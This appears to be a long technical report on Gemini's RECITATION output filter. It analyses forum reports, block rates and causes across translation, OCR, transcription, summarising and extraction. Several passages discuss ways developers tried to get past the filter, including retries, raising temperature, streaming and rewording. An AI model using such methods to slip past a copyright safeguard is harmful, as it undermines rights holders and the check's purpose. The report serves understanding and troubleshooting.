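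How much a model's answer varies between attempts depends on the task. Suppose the check requires a match of 50 tokens. If a model explaining a concept has a 98% chance of following a stock passage at each token, it will reproduce all 50 about 36% of the time. If it is copying a document and the chance is 99.9%, it will do so about 95% of the time. A retry would therefore help with the explanation but usually fail with the copying. Longer documents also contain more passages that might match, which makes an attempt without a match even less likely.

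This fits the more persistent failures. *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* describes a File Search prompt that was blocked every time. *Gemini 3.5 Flash API returns empty output file for specific stage2_chunk requests* reports a request that still failed after three retries, while two other large files went through. Both tasks drew on supplied documents, so Gemini may have produced much the same wording on each attempt.

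Small changes to a request can also change the answer. One developer in *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* was using gemini-1.0-pro-001 at a temperature of 0.2 and traced the blocks to data from one day. The developer eventually got the response they needed by changing the number of JSON objects in each request, adjusting how requests ran in parallel and running the code repeatedly. The number of objects affects the prompt and therefore the output. Running requests in parallel shouldn't affect the wording, so any benefit from that change probably came from the extra attempts.

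Bloom filter errors are a poor explanation for this variation. The hash functions give the same positions for the same text every time, so an unchanged filter would produce the same error. If two identical answers got different results, something else would have to be the cause, such as an update to the stored text or two servers running different versions of the check. None of the developers posted two identical answers with different results.

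The developer with the job descriptions said all the prompts broke as soon as gemini-1.5-flash moved from preview to production. Google may have changed the check at that point, or the production model may have copied its sources more closely.

### Does streaming trigger fewer blocks?

One person replying in *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* advised developers to stream responses because this would "detect way less recitation" than requesting the whole response at once. The reply included no model version, failure rate or comparison of the same prompts with and without streaming.

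Streaming could plausibly have this effect if the check examines each streamed piece separately. Suppose the check requires 50 matching tokens and each piece has 40. No match could then reach the required length. Even with longer pieces, some matches would cross a boundary and go undetected. The effect would disappear if the check joined the end of each piece to the next.

Google counts a segment's start and end positions from the beginning of the first text in the stream, not from the beginning of the current piece. This suggests that the check keeps track of the whole stream. It doesn't prove that the check can find a match that spans more than one piece, since a program could examine each piece separately and still number the positions continuously.

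Streaming could also make blocks seem less common than they are, because a user may see an interrupted answer as a partial success but an empty response as a failure. Streaming doesn't prevent every block, since the legal assistant's answers were still interrupted. A fair comparison would send the same prompts many times with and without streaming and count every RECITATION finish reason, including those that arrive after some text.

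## Translating, summarising and proofreading published text

Translating, summarising and proofreading all rework an existing document, so the output can easily match text online. A proofread article is nearly identical to the original, and a summary often quotes its source. A translation shares few words with the original, but if someone has already published a translation of the same text, Gemini may reproduce it from its training data.

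### A Hebrew text and its English translation

*Is there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, contains the most detailed report of a blocked translation. A developer sent gemini-1.5-flash a 1,600-token prompt asking it to translate what they described as a biblical passage written in Hebrew by a rabbi who died 2,000 years ago. The response contained no translation, only the finish reason RECITATION, four safety ratings of "negligible" and one citation. The citation linked to Sefaria, a free online library of Jewish texts, and gave start and end positions of 52 and 1908.

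These positions refer to Gemini's output, not to the Hebrew prompt. Google measures them in bytes and excludes the end position, so the flagged stretch was 1,908 − 52 = 1,856 bytes long. In English that is about 1,850 characters, or roughly 330 words. It began after 52 bytes, enough for a heading or an opening clause. If Gemini had been repeating the Hebrew, at two bytes a letter, the stretch would have held at most 928 letters, and fewer with spaces, punctuation or vowel signs.

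The positions also show that Gemini had written at least 1,908 bytes before the block. In English that would be more than 400 tokens, yet the response reported 1,600 tokens in total, all for the prompt. This is good evidence that the API can leave withheld text out of its token counts. The response gave the average log probability as "NaN" (not a number), the usual result of dividing zero by zero, which would happen if the software averaged over no tokens.

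The link leads to II Samuel 24:14–17, with midrash (rabbinic commentary) open beside the verses. The developer noticed that the page translated only part of the prompt's text. The four verses are about 800 characters long in the King James Version, less than half the length of the flagged text, so an English version of them alone can't account for the match. The midrash might account for the rest, which would fit the developer's description of a text by a rabbi. The check might also have joined several nearby matches into one segment.

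The developer took the link to mean that Gemini had searched the internet instead of translating, but comparing the output with stored text would produce the same link without a live search.

Two people who translate the same passage independently are unlikely to choose the same wording for 330 words. In verse 14, David asks to fall into God's hands instead of human ones. The King James Version ends with "let me not fall into the hand of man", while the modern version in Sefaria's *II Samuel.24.4* has "let me not fall into human hands". Ignoring punctuation, the two versions share at most seven consecutive words in that verse.

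A larger comparison also found little overlap. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, had several models translate Osman Agha's 1724 memoir from Ottoman Turkish and compared the results with an English translation published in 2021. Gemini 1.5 scored 9.28 on BLEU, which measures shared runs of one to four words on a scale from 0 to 100. Mistakes also lower the score, and Ottoman Turkish is difficult for these models, but Gemini was evidently not reproducing the published translation.

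The Hebrew case therefore looks more like memorisation than coincidence. If Gemini was reproducing a published translation, the developer would have received another translator's work rather than a new translation, and the block was easier to justify than the developer thought. A check that compares meanings could also have flagged an original translation. No one posted the withheld text, so it isn't possible to tell which happened.

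Another forum member reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro produced 3,000 tokens "of this" while Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 stopped. Google may have applied the check differently to the two models, or Pro may have worded its translation differently. The comparison is weak because the member did not say how many attempts they made. They may also have used a longer passage or asked for more than a translation, since the output was nearly twice as long as the original prompt and English usually needs fewer tokens than Hebrew.

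### Free originals and protected translations

The developer objected that nobody owns a text that old. That is true of the Hebrew text of II Samuel, but an English translation may still be under copyright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration for Derivative Works* lists translation among the kinds of new authorship that a person can claim. According to the Office, a new version doesn't restore copyright in the old text or stop others from making their own versions. Anyone may therefore translate II Samuel, but copying a recent translation may require permission.

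Sefaria's licences follow the same distinction. Its *How to Find and Understand Licensing or Copyright Information* explains that each version of a text has its own licence and that different languages count as separate editions. For example, the Jewish Publication Society's 2023 translation of Exodus is free for non-commercial use with attribution, so a student could rely on that licence but a developer with a paid product couldn't.

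The society's 1985 translation of the Hebrew Bible had stricter terms. It became Sefaria's default English version in June 2016, and the Jewish Publication Society (2017) described it as free for use only on Sefaria. In the forum thread, the developer quoted Sefaria's statement that most of its texts have a Creative Commons licence, a public-domain notice or a copyright notice, but this doesn't show that a particular translation is free. Sefaria adds that it hasn't verified the copyright status of texts with no licence or public-domain notice.

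The link in the blocked response doesn't identify the translation, because Sefaria has carried at least two modern English versions of the chapter. In Sefaria's *II Samuel.24*, the prophet Gad asks what reply to take back to "Him who sent me", while the other copy of the chapter has "the One who sent me". The citation also had no title or licence, so the developer couldn't have used the link to look up the terms of the matching text.

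One person who replied in the thread thought the check made "no allowance for fair use" and didn't recognise that old Bible verses might be in the public domain. That may be true, but this case doesn't prove it, because the matching translation may have been under copyright. The King James Version would be a better test because it dates from 1611 and people can generally copy it without permission, unlike more modern translations (Beliefnet, 2026). If Gemini regularly stopped while reproducing a King James chapter, that would show that the age of the wording doesn't prevent a halt.

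### Untranslated text without a recitation block

Models also write refusals when asked to translate some texts. In *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs*, Briakou, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied eight language models' entries in a machine translation competition, across eight language pairs. The models mainly refused text they treated as harmful or copyrighted, and non-linguistic material such as web addresses, emojis and code. Claude 3.5 was considerably more sensitive to copyright and safety, while Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to refuse non-linguistic material. Most models explained their refusals, but Phi-3-Medium and Aya23 returned empty outputs.

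A chatbot's stated refusal to reproduce text can resemble a recitation block. Beliefnet reports that a chatbot asked to read Genesis 2 aloud declined because of "copyright restrictions" and offered a summary. Asking the model to explain its objection may help with such a refusal but has no obvious effect on a recitation block.

Safety filters can leave even larger gaps in a translation. Tekgürler sent Gemini 1.5 Pro the Ottoman memoir one sentence at a time. The first pass left 208 of 755 sentences untranslated, and a second pass recovered 34 of them. The remaining 174, or 23% of the total, all had flags for categories such as harassment or sexually explicit content, which is unsurprising in an account of war and captivity. Results were similar for a German version of the book, where 327 of 1,699 sentences were flagged and left untranslated.

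Another German sentence returned nothing in either pass and had no safety flag. A text match could explain this, but Tekgürler doesn't report the finish reason. Recitation doesn't otherwise appear in the results, even though English, German and modern Turkish translations of the memoir already existed. Translating one sentence at a time may have helped, because each answer was too short to contain a long match.

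### A site owner's own pages

Halas had a stronger claim to the text than the developer with the Hebrew passage, because Gemini cited only Halas's own web pages as sources. But it's unclear from the post which model was used, or whether the failed task was translating the pages or modifying them. The two tasks would produce matches in different ways.

A page modified in the same language keeps much of its original wording, which easily explains a match with the live page. A literal match is harder to explain for a translated page, unless the site already has a version in the target language. If Halas's site was multilingual, a new French translation could have matched the existing French page.

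The citations show that Google had a record of where the matching text appeared. Its software could determine from the addresses that every match came from a single website, but it would need evidence connecting that website to the person who sent the request. An API key identifies a customer's project, and nothing in an ordinary Gemini request links that project to a publisher.

Proof that Halas controlled the site wouldn't fully settle the matter either, because websites often publish guest articles, press releases and licensed material that belong to other people. Conversely, an author may own an article that appears only on a magazine's website.

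Stating in the prompt that the user has the right to use a text doesn't seem to help. The developer in *Encountering the finishReason* had full legal permission to use a set of documents and made sure the prompt reflected this, but the blocks continued. Anyone can claim permission, so Google would have good reason not to accept such a statement without proof. A check that examines only the output wouldn't take the statement into account.

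The reply Halas received offered no way to identify oneself as the owner. Google could exempt passages that already appear in the prompt, which would avoid some of these blocks without establishing ownership. This would help with a modified page, but a French translation of an English page would need another exemption.

### Proofreading and editing

Public reports about proofreading are scarce. Halas's post appears to be the only one about an author changing their own published prose, and it doesn't describe the changes. There is no public count of how often Gemini blocks proofread text and no comparison between light and heavy editing.

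Proofreading published text risks triggering the check because most of the output repeats the original. Suppose Gemini proofreads a 1,000-word article that is already online and corrects 20 separate words. The corrections divide the remaining 980 words into at most 21 unchanged stretches, so at least one stretch must have 47 words or more. If the errors fall at random, the longest stretch will average about 170 words. More corrections would shorten the stretches, but the number of corrections depends on how many errors the article contains.

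Refactoring code is the closest well-described parallel, because it also means improving text that the user supplies. The developer in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason* found that refactoring could trigger the check, and argued that it made no sense to stop users from testing a refactoring tool on copyrighted code or a famous code file. Proofreading usually changes less than refactoring, which can rename variables and reorganise whole functions, so proofreading published prose should be at least as likely to trigger the check.

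The lack of reports may be partly because people usually proofread before they publish. A new draft may not appear in any existing collection of text, so Gemini can return it almost unchanged without creating a match. People may also proofread in a chat application, where they don't see a finish reason and so wouldn't know to report RECITATION.

A developer could test whether prior publication causes the blocks by having the same Gemini model proofread unpublished articles and old web articles of similar length and style, with the same instructions. If only the old articles triggered blocks, prior publication would be the likely cause. Posting the unpublished articles online and repeating the test the next day would be less informative, because Google might not have added them to its store of published text yet.

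### Summaries of PDFs and other documents

A summary needs fewer of the source's words than a proofread copy, but it can still contain a long run of matching text. Names, definitions and legal terms are hard to paraphrase without changing the meaning, and models often reuse a document's wording when stating its conclusions. A single matching segment, such as a quotation, may be enough to block a mostly original summary.

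In *RECITATION and Quality Assurance*, a developer who used Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarise PDFs reported that RECITATION was the most common problem. Some summaries were also too short or irrelevant. A respondent asked for an example PDF and the error, but the thread contains neither. It is therefore unclear whether the PDFs were published documents, how many failed, or whether the summaries quoted them.

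The short summaries might be a separate problem. If the developer streamed the answers, a recitation block could have left only the opening of a summary. But a block doesn't explain an irrelevant summary, which is more likely to come from a poor prompt, badly extracted PDF text or the model's mistakes. Recording the finish reason with each summary would help distinguish interrupted answers from poor ones.

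The only count for a comparable task comes from the developer who used gemini-1.5-flash-001 to extract information from scientific papers. Five of 30 papers failed (17%), but the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 35%. In *How to translate "finish_reason": 4 from GenerateContentResponse into something meaningful?*, the developer says the errors persisted when several of the files were retried individually on another day. The papers had only about 6,000 to 8,000 tokens each, so a block doesn't require a very long prompt.

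The legal assistant and File Search reports show that the problem also affects summaries and questions about private documents. These documents can contain standard clauses or quote published material, so parts of them can match published text even if the full document has never been online.

### Search grounding

Grounding with Google Search lets Gemini draw on current web pages. According to Google, this makes answers more accurate and up to date, and the API returns source links with the answer. Since Gemini 2.0, the model has been able to decide when to search.

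An answer based on a web page is most reliable when it stays close to the page, and some questions call for the exact wording of a rule or official statement. But because the page is already online, the closer the answer stays to it, the more likely the recitation check is to find a match. Source links don't prevent a block, even though they give the credit that an ordinary quotation would need.

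In *Gemeni 2.5 models*, a developer reported getting RECITATION and no answer when using search grounding with two preview models, gemini-2.5-pro-preview-05-06 and gemini-2.5-flash-preview-05-20. The developer called the check "much too aggressive" and said it was very difficult to use search grounding without triggering it. The post gives no failure rate but includes the results of three attempted remedies.

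The developer first raised the temperature to 1.5, which worked sometimes but not reliably. This would be expected if the check looks for long runs of matching tokens. Suppose a run of 50 triggers it, and the model has only one alternative to the source's wording at each step. If the source's next token has a probability of 0.99 at a temperature of 1, raising the temperature to 1.5 reduces the chance of copying all 50 from about 60% to about 10%. If the probability is 0.999, as it might be in a direct quotation, the chance falls only from about 95% to about 61%.

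A higher temperature makes harmless synonyms more likely, but it also makes wrong dates and names more likely, which undermines the accuracy that grounding is supposed to provide.

Removing an instruction to quote the sources also reduced the number of blocks, but they remained too frequent for the developer's purpose. The reduction suggests that direct quotation caused some of the blocks. The rest could have come from quotations that Gemini included anyway, or from paraphrases too close to the original. This remedy is unsuitable for applications that have to show a source's exact words, such as legal research tools.

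The third remedy, making the prompts very simple, helped a little. A simpler question may produce a shorter answer with fewer passages that could match. It may also lead the model to search less often, so that fewer answers draw on web pages. The developer didn't report answer lengths or search counts that could distinguish between these explanations.

Developers who supply their own search results can encounter the same finish reason. One person in *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* was building a system that retrieves relevant documents and passes them to Gemini with each question, and reported that the error appeared at random. Different questions retrieve different passages, and some are easier to paraphrase than others, so failures could look random even if particular passages caused them. Logging the retrieved passages with each finish reason would show whether the same passages recur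 in blocked requests.

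## Transcription and structured extraction

A summary can still be useful if Gemini rewords the source, but a transcription of a scanned book or a recording must reproduce the exact words, and data extracted from a document must usually keep its names and clauses unchanged. If the source is already online, a correct answer is the closest possible match to existing text and therefore the most likely to trigger the recitation check.

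### Accuracy and the length of a match

Current models copy accurately enough to produce very long matches. The DAISY Consortium's *Can a Vision LLM Faithfully Transcribe Two Million Words?* reports a test in which Gemini 3.5 Flash converted a public inquiry's 317-page report from PDF to structured text. In about 70,000 words of comparable prose, the testers found four changes to the wording. Gemini corrected two mistakes, altered the spelling of one proper noun and turned the surname "Mae" into "Mac". Four changes divide the prose into five unchanged stretches, so at least one must have been about 14,000 words or longer, ignoring the headings and page markers that Gemini added.

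The testers counted even helpful corrections as defects, because libraries and publishers need the author's original words. When they then told Gemini to transcribe character for character, it made zero to two changes in each of five runs, which also brought the transcription closer to the published report.

Exact copying doesn't always lead to a block, though. The article covers at least six full conversions, or 1,902 pages, and mentions no recitation blocks. If Google had blocked one page in 50, about 38 pages would have been missing. The testers may have resubmitted a few failed pages without saying so, but an article about accuracy would probably have mentioned that many missing pages.

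### Public-domain books

*New RECITATION false positives in public domain works* reports that Google wrongly blocked one page in 50 when a developer used gemini-3-flash-preview for optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text. Earlier, Google had wrongly blocked about one page in 2,000. The pages came from public-domain books that were hundreds of years old. The developer ran the work in batch mode, where Google processes a large set of requests together instead of answering each one immediately.

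If pages are blocked at random, a 300-page book has an 86% chance of being transcribed in full at the old rate. At the new rate, the chance is 0.2%, and an average of six pages will be missing. Someone then has to find those pages and transcribe them another way.

The developer added the book's title to the prompt and stated that it was in the public domain, but this made no apparent difference. The developer could not use a higher temperature because the transcription had to be faithful. When the developer resubmitted the failed pages, 90% of them failed again, so the blocks depended mainly on the page's content rather than chance.

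It's less clear why the rate rose. The old rate came from different books, and some books have far more copies online than others. The developer was also paying 2.5 times as much as for the previous books, so something else had probably changed, such as the model or the amount of text per page. Resubmitting 2,000 pages that had passed earlier would help separate these causes. About 40 of them should now fail if Google had made the check stricter, but only about one if the new books were the problem.

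These blocks are good evidence that a text's age doesn't exempt it from the check. The main doubt is whether the developer was scanning original editions, since a modern edition can include material still under copyright, such as an introduction or notes. But it would be odd for the developer to overlook this when the prompt described the book as public domain.

A language model can also add remembered text to a transcription. *olmOCR* (Poznanski, Borchardt and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that converts PDFs to plain text. It reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, when given only the image of a page, tended to complete unfinished sentences and was unreliable where the image was unclear. Gemini might likewise fill in a faded line of a famous book from memory, and including the title in the prompt could encourage this. That would be real recitation in an ordinary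 OCR job, but it is unlikely to explain most of the 400 blocks, since the model has little need to rely on memory when a page is legible.

### Extracting data from documents

Unlike transcription, extraction returns only selected parts of a document, often as JSON with a fixed set of fields. To avoid blocks while extracting text from documents, the rights holder in *Encountering the finishReason* stated in the prompt that they had permission, described the task as OCR instead of text generation, and required the output to follow a JSON schema. Google still blocked responses frequently. The post doesn't include a model version or a count of blocked responses, so we can't tell whether any of the three methods helped a little.

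Describing the task as OCR or supplying a schema is unlikely to help much in avoiding a RECITATION stop. Describing the task as OCR tells the model to copy exactly, which makes a match more likely. A schema doesn't control the words inside each field. In a schema for leases, the fields for the tenant's name, start date and rent each take only a few words from the document, but a field for the full repair clause may contain a long passage that appears in thousands of other leases.

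Requests for short fields can also trigger RECITATION. In *Gemini 1.5 Flash*, a developer compared pairs of documents and asked for keywords and ratings as JSON. Gemini would not extract more than four or five words from most of the documents "due to recitation issues". The check probably doesn't block matches of about six words, since that would stop most ordinary answers. The developer also reports that Gemini, when told to extract no more than 20 keywords from one document, would return 150 from both. This may help to explain the blocks, because its answers could contain much more of the source than requested.

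*Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* gives a failure rate of roughly 95% for job descriptions, the highest in any public report. Employers often reuse text across vacancies, such as a company description or an equal-opportunity statement, so even a new advertisement can contain paragraphs that have been online for years.

The developer who wanted keywords had more trouble after gemini-1.5-flash moved from preview to production, and the job-description prompts began failing at the same time. The tasks are similar, and one person may have written both posts. If the reports are independent, their shared timing is fair evidence of a change at Google.

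Martin_Phee processed 3,000 PDFs of FDA documents one day and got "a ton" of RECITATION errors the next. If none of the first day's files triggered a block, the true rate for such files was probably below one in 1,000. (With no failures in *n* independent attempts, the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3/*n*.) The post gives no number for the second day, so the size of the change is unknown.

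Gemini may have cited a patent application because the matching passage appeared in both the application and an FDA document. Drug companies write many of the documents that the FDA publishes, and a company may describe the same compound or clinical trial in much the same words when it applies for a patent. The check might then name whichever document it had stored. Some text on the FDA's website would also be a company's work and not the government's, so the developer's view that it was free of copyright may not hold for every page.

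### Speech transcription

Audio input can also trigger the check. In *Recitation Error Issue w/ Audio*, a developer described transcribing publicly available recordings that they said were free of copyright. Many files had worked, but one repeatedly failed with RECITATION. The developer suspected that a transcript of it was already online and argued that this was no reason to reject a new one.

Gemini blocked another forum member's recording of "Arthur the Rat", a short story that fieldworkers for the *Dictionary of American Regional English* had people read aloud to compare their pronunciations. The forum member had used the recording and its accurate transcript to count Gemini's transcription errors. This worked for some time, and "then one day, it stopped being accepted."

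The recording is useful as a test because its transcript is published, but the check could also match the model's output against that transcript. The same applies to many public test sets for speech recognition and OCR, whose correct answers are also public. A model that makes many mistakes might pass the check where an accurate one fails. The sudden change is harder to explain, since the story and transcript had been public throughout. A change in the check or its stored documents would explain it, as would a newer model that transcribed the story more accurately.

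Some other well-known audio has not triggered a RECITATION halt. In *Gemini Flash 2.5 transcription (gemini-2.5-flash-preview-04-17)*, posted in April 2025 or later, dsoudakov complained that Gemini kept adding a notice from LibriVox, a library of public-domain audiobooks read by volunteers. The notice, about 170 characters long, identifies the recording as public domain and names the reader. The unwanted text came to about 170 kilobytes, which would be roughly 1,000 copies. Another user replied that they also got the notice when transcribing a LibriVox audiobook, because the reader speaks it at the start.

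Most of that notice is identical in thousands of recordings, and it almost certainly appears on many web pages. If every long match led to a block, dsoudakov should have received very little text. Google may exempt stock phrases that appear in many documents, or it may have applied the check less strictly to that preview model. Repeated syllables from noisy audio seemed to trigger the check in *No response due to RECITATION finishReason*, but dsoudakov's result shows that repetition alone can't be enough.

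Google now offers a dedicated transcription model, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. According to Google's *Audio transcription*, it can identify speakers, timestamp each word, and optionally remove hesitations. Accurate transcription is therefore a use that Google advertises. The sample code uses the Interactions API, so a recitation block there should arrive as an error rather than a finish reason.

### Measured block rates

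None of the developers' figures comes from a controlled test. People usually post when their software breaks, so forum reports make blocks look more common than they are for a typical user. The reports can show that a task failed on a particular model, and sometimes that it kept failing, but not how often such tasks fail in general.

The figures are also in different units, since the book developer counted pages and the developer with the job descriptions counted requests, each containing a whole advertisement. If one page in 50 were blocked and the blocks were independent, a request covering 50 pages would fail about 64% of the time. An equally strict check can therefore produce very different failure rates in two projects.

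*olmOCR* describes how Poznanski and colleagues compared several models in October 2024 to find one that could transcribe PDF pages as training data for their own tool. They judged the quality of Gemini 1.5 acceptable but rejected it because "a high proportion" of prompts returned RECITATION errors. They chose GPT-4o instead and used it to process about 266,000 pages, most from PDFs on public websites and the rest from public-domain books.

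The team tried again with Gemini 1.5 Flash in February 2025 and found that fewer than 0.3% of prompts had the error. On a job the size of theirs, 0.3% would be about 800 pages. Google may have relaxed the check, but the team may also have used different pages or a different version of the model. They don't report how many pages they tried either time. Even with no failures, they would have needed about 1,000 pages to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.3%.

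This drop and the later rise in the book project suggest that block rates can change greatly within months, so a developer who tests Gemini on a sample of documents can't safely assume that the full job will have the same block rate.

Other studies count the outputs that Gemini failed to deliver but either attribute them to another cause or don't separate the causes. *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* (2026) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned nothing for 4 of 21,599 test sentences, which it attributes to safety filters that blocked political content. Even if all four were recitation blocks, the rate would be about 0.02%. That is an upper limit for translating single sentences, but it is weak evidence about whole pages.

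*Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* (2026) gives results for 14 cases from an attempt to transcribe handwritten court records with Gemini 3 Pro. Three transcriptions were acceptable, nine had the wrong number of lines and contained invented text, and two cases returned no output. The researchers don't give a finish reason for those two. Recitation is an unlikely cause, because Gemini could rarely read the manuscripts well enough to reproduce an existing transcript. They were more likely empty responses marked STOP, which other developers also got from Gemini 3 Pro.

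| Source | Task | Model | Outputs lost | Cause given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New RECITATION false positives in public domain works* | OCR of old books | gemini-3-flash-preview | 1 in 50 pages; total not given | RECITATION |
| *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* | Data from job descriptions | gemini-1.5-flash | About 95%; total not given | RECITATION |
| *How to translate "finish_reason": 4 from GenerateContentResponse into something meaningful?* | Data from scientific papers | gemini-1.5-flash-001 | 5 of 30 (17%) | RECITATION |
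| Poznanski and colleagues | OCR of PDF pages | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Below 0.3%; total not given | RECITATION |
| *BM25-Augmented Many-Shot Translation for Low-Resource North-Eastern Indian Languages* | Translation of sentences | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4 of 21,599 (0.018%) | Safety filters |
| *Democratizing the medieval English legal tradition* | Transcription of manuscripts | Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 14 (14%) | Not given |

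Of the four RECITATION figures, only the one for scientific papers includes both the number of failures and the number of attempts, and it comes from a forum post about 30 files.

*CRADLE Bench* (2025) shows how researchers could report such losses. The study tested whether models could recognise signs of a mental health crisis in 600 texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no valid output for 14 of them, which the researchers traced in the API logs to PROHIBITED_CONTENT, a separate finish reason from RECITATION. They published one set of scores for the 586 texts that Gemini had answered and another that counted the 14 blocked texts as errors, so readers can see how well the model performs when it answers and how much the filter lowers its scores.

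If an evaluation doesn't record the finish reason, recitation blocks can be mistaken for other complete failures or for transcription errors. *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?* (2026) tested how faithfully models transcribe documents and excluded outputs that looked like complete failures, such as those that had fewer than 20 characters or began with a refusal. In one comparison, this removed 8 documents (0.5%) for Gemini 3 Flash and 91 (6.1%) for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The study lists repetition and hallucination as failures for these models. A response blocked for recitation before it returned any text would be excluded under the 20-character rule, like any other empty response, but one blocked after two paragraphs would pass the filter, and its missing text would count as a transcription error.

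Excluding blocked documents can also distort the accuracy scores. The recitation check is most likely to block documents whose text is widely available online, which a model may be able to transcribe partly from memory. The remaining documents may be harder, so the published score could understate Gemini's accuracy.

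## Settings that do not reach the check, and Google's replies

Google documents no setting that turns off or relaxes the recitation check on either the Gemini Developer API or Vertex AI. Developers have tried the safety settings, an option in one of Google's client libraries, instructions to the model, and statements that they own the text, but none of these controls the check. Google may have relaxed the check for individual customers by private agreement, but there is no public evidence that it has.

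### Safety settings

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* describes three kinds of filter on Gemini's output in Vertex AI. Configurable content filters cover hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit material and dangerous content, and developers can set a threshold for each category. Non-configurable safety filters cover child sexual abuse material and sensitive personal information. A separate citation filter produces the RECITATION finish reason, and recitation isn't one of the categories with an adjustable threshold.

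A content filter gives each response two scores per category, for how likely the text is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be. The threshold determines which scores lead to a block. At BLOCK_ONLY_HIGH, for example, Google's default method blocks a response if either score is high. BLOCK_NONE and OFF both stop the blocking, but only BLOCK_NONE returns the scores, which developers can use to apply their own rules. These thresholds act on harm scores, and a long quotation from a tax form can match a stored document while scoring close to zero in every category.

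A report in *Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* is consistent with this. A developer using gemini-1.0-pro-001 still got RECITATION blocks with the threshold at BLOCK_NONE. On newer models there may be nothing left to relax, because Google Cloud gives OFF as the default from gemini-2.5-flash onwards. (A sample request in the same guide labels BLOCK_MEDIUM_AND_ABOVE as the default, so it's safer to set the value explicitly.)

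Google has also used thresholds for a filter that doesn't cover a category of harm. Its jailbreak classifier, which checks for prompts that try to get around the model's safeguards, stays off until a developer sets a threshold. Google could presumably offer a recitation threshold in the same way, so the lack of one is probably a choice rather than a technical limit.

Changing client libraries wouldn't help either, because a library can only pass on settings that Google's API accepts. Vercel's *Google* lists the safety settings that the AI SDK, the library in Daniel's legal assistant, can send to Gemini. These are harm categories and thresholds, with no option for recitation.

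### Response validation

The Vertex AI library for Python has a chat option called response_validation. When it is on, the library raises an error if a response didn't finish normally. The developer whose requests for 30 cities and for the numbers from 1 to 100 failed got this "ResponseValidationError". The name suggests that validation caused the failure and that turning it off would restore the answer.

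*No response due to RECITATION finishReason* reports that turning off response validation made no difference when refactoring code with gemini-1.5-pro-preview-0409. Validation happens in the developer's own program, after the response has arrived. By then the text is gone because, according to Google Cloud, a filter that blocks a response clears its content field. With validation off, the program continues with an empty response and may fail later when it tries to read the text.

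The response_validation option also belongs to the Vertex AI library. Google Cloud says that releases of this library after June 2026 don't support Gemini, and it directs developers to the newer Google Gen AI library. Old forum advice about the option is therefore of little use for new software.

### System instructions and claims of ownership

A system instruction is text that a developer supplies to guide the model throughout a conversation. According to Google Cloud, system instructions directly influence how the model behaves, whereas filters only block harmful output. Google doesn't describe any way for an instruction to change what a filter blocks.

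An instruction can still affect the outcome indirectly by changing what the model writes. "Summarise this lease in your own words" should make a long match less likely. "I own this lease" does not call for different wording, so the check receives much the same text as before. This would explain why the rights holder in *Encountering the finishReason* kept getting blocked responses after stating their permission in the prompt and describing the task as OCR in the system instructions.

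Filters don't give the model feedback, so in a chat it gets no direct signal that Google blocked its last answer. If a user asks why the answer stopped, any explanation the model gives is a guess. Nothing prompts it to reword the answer on a second attempt unless the developer's program does.

### Vertex AI and special agreements

Some developers have wondered whether paying for Vertex AI, Google's business service, would help. Daniel asked whether Google lets developers disable or tune the check on the Developer API, or only on Vertex AI, and the post has no recorded answer. After RECITATION repeatedly interrupted legitimate uses of a Flash model, another developer asked in *Finish reason RECITATION* whether it worked differently on Vertex AI. The only recorded reply came from a user who had encountered the same error on Vertex AI.

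*Gemini API finishReason RECITATION* contains several more complaints about Vertex AI, including one from a developer whose company gave up on it, so moving there doesn't remove the check. Moving might still change how often blocks occur, but nobody has published a comparison of the same prompts on both services. The developer who got empty answers marked STOP had no further trouble after moving to Vertex AI, but those failures were probably not recitation blocks, so that case isn't evidence that moving reduces them.

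Google gives some business customers more control over the harm filters. In *Issue with LLM-specific metrics in Google Cloud Vertex AI Evaluation Framework*, a user who was comparing summarisation prompts got an error because the request used BLOCK_NONE, which Google restricts. According to the error message, customers could get access by joining an allowlist through their Google account team or by switching to monthly invoiced billing. The message concerned only the harm threshold and did not mention recitation. The restriction matters less now that OFF is the default and stops the same blocking.

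An authorised representative of a customer can also use Google's *Agents Safety Filter Allowlist Form* to ask Google to remove automated filtering for "select safety attributes" in its Agents and CX consoles. Google typically adds approved customers to the allowlist in three to five business days. Google Cloud's filter guide doesn't classify recitation as a safety attribute, so the form is unlikely to cover it.

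Like the recitation check, Gemini's filter for personal data can withhold information that the user supplied. *Disable Gemini SPII* describes an application that extracts information from users' own documents. When a user wanted a social security number, Gemini stopped with the finish reason SPII, which stands for sensitive personally identifiable information.

Google labels the SPII filter non-configurable. It doesn't say whether the citation filter is configurable, but it documents no setting for it. In practice, developers can't adjust either filter, though Google hasn't publicly ruled out an exception for recitation. A large customer could reasonably ask its account team for one, preferably before building a product that depends on exact copying.

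### Google's description of the citation filter

According to the citation filter section of Google Cloud's guide, Google intends the platform's code features to produce original content, and Gemini is designed to limit the replication of existing content "at length". If Gemini quotes extensively from a web page, it cites the page. For code, the citation may include an open-source licence, and the developer is responsible for complying with it.

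This describes a system that lets a quotation through and credits the source. It doesn't explain when the system cites a long quotation and when it halts instead, which a developer with a blocked response needs to know. The focus on code licences is also little help to somebody scanning a book or summarising a contract.

When several web pages have the same content, Gemini tries to cite a popular one. A developer may therefore see a link to a document they have never used, even if it contains the same text they submitted. This helps explain the patent citation in Martin_Phee's case, although Google doesn't explain how it measures popularity.

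### The troubleshooting guide

Google's troubleshooting guide for the Developer API explains the RECITATION stop in one sentence, saying the output "may resemble certain data". It suggests making the prompt and context "as unique as possible" and using a higher temperature. The developer with the Hebrew passage quoted the same advice in *Is there a workaround for the 'Recitation' response?* while using gemini-1.5-flash. The advice was still in the guide in late October 2026, more than a year after Google shut that model down on 29 September 2025.

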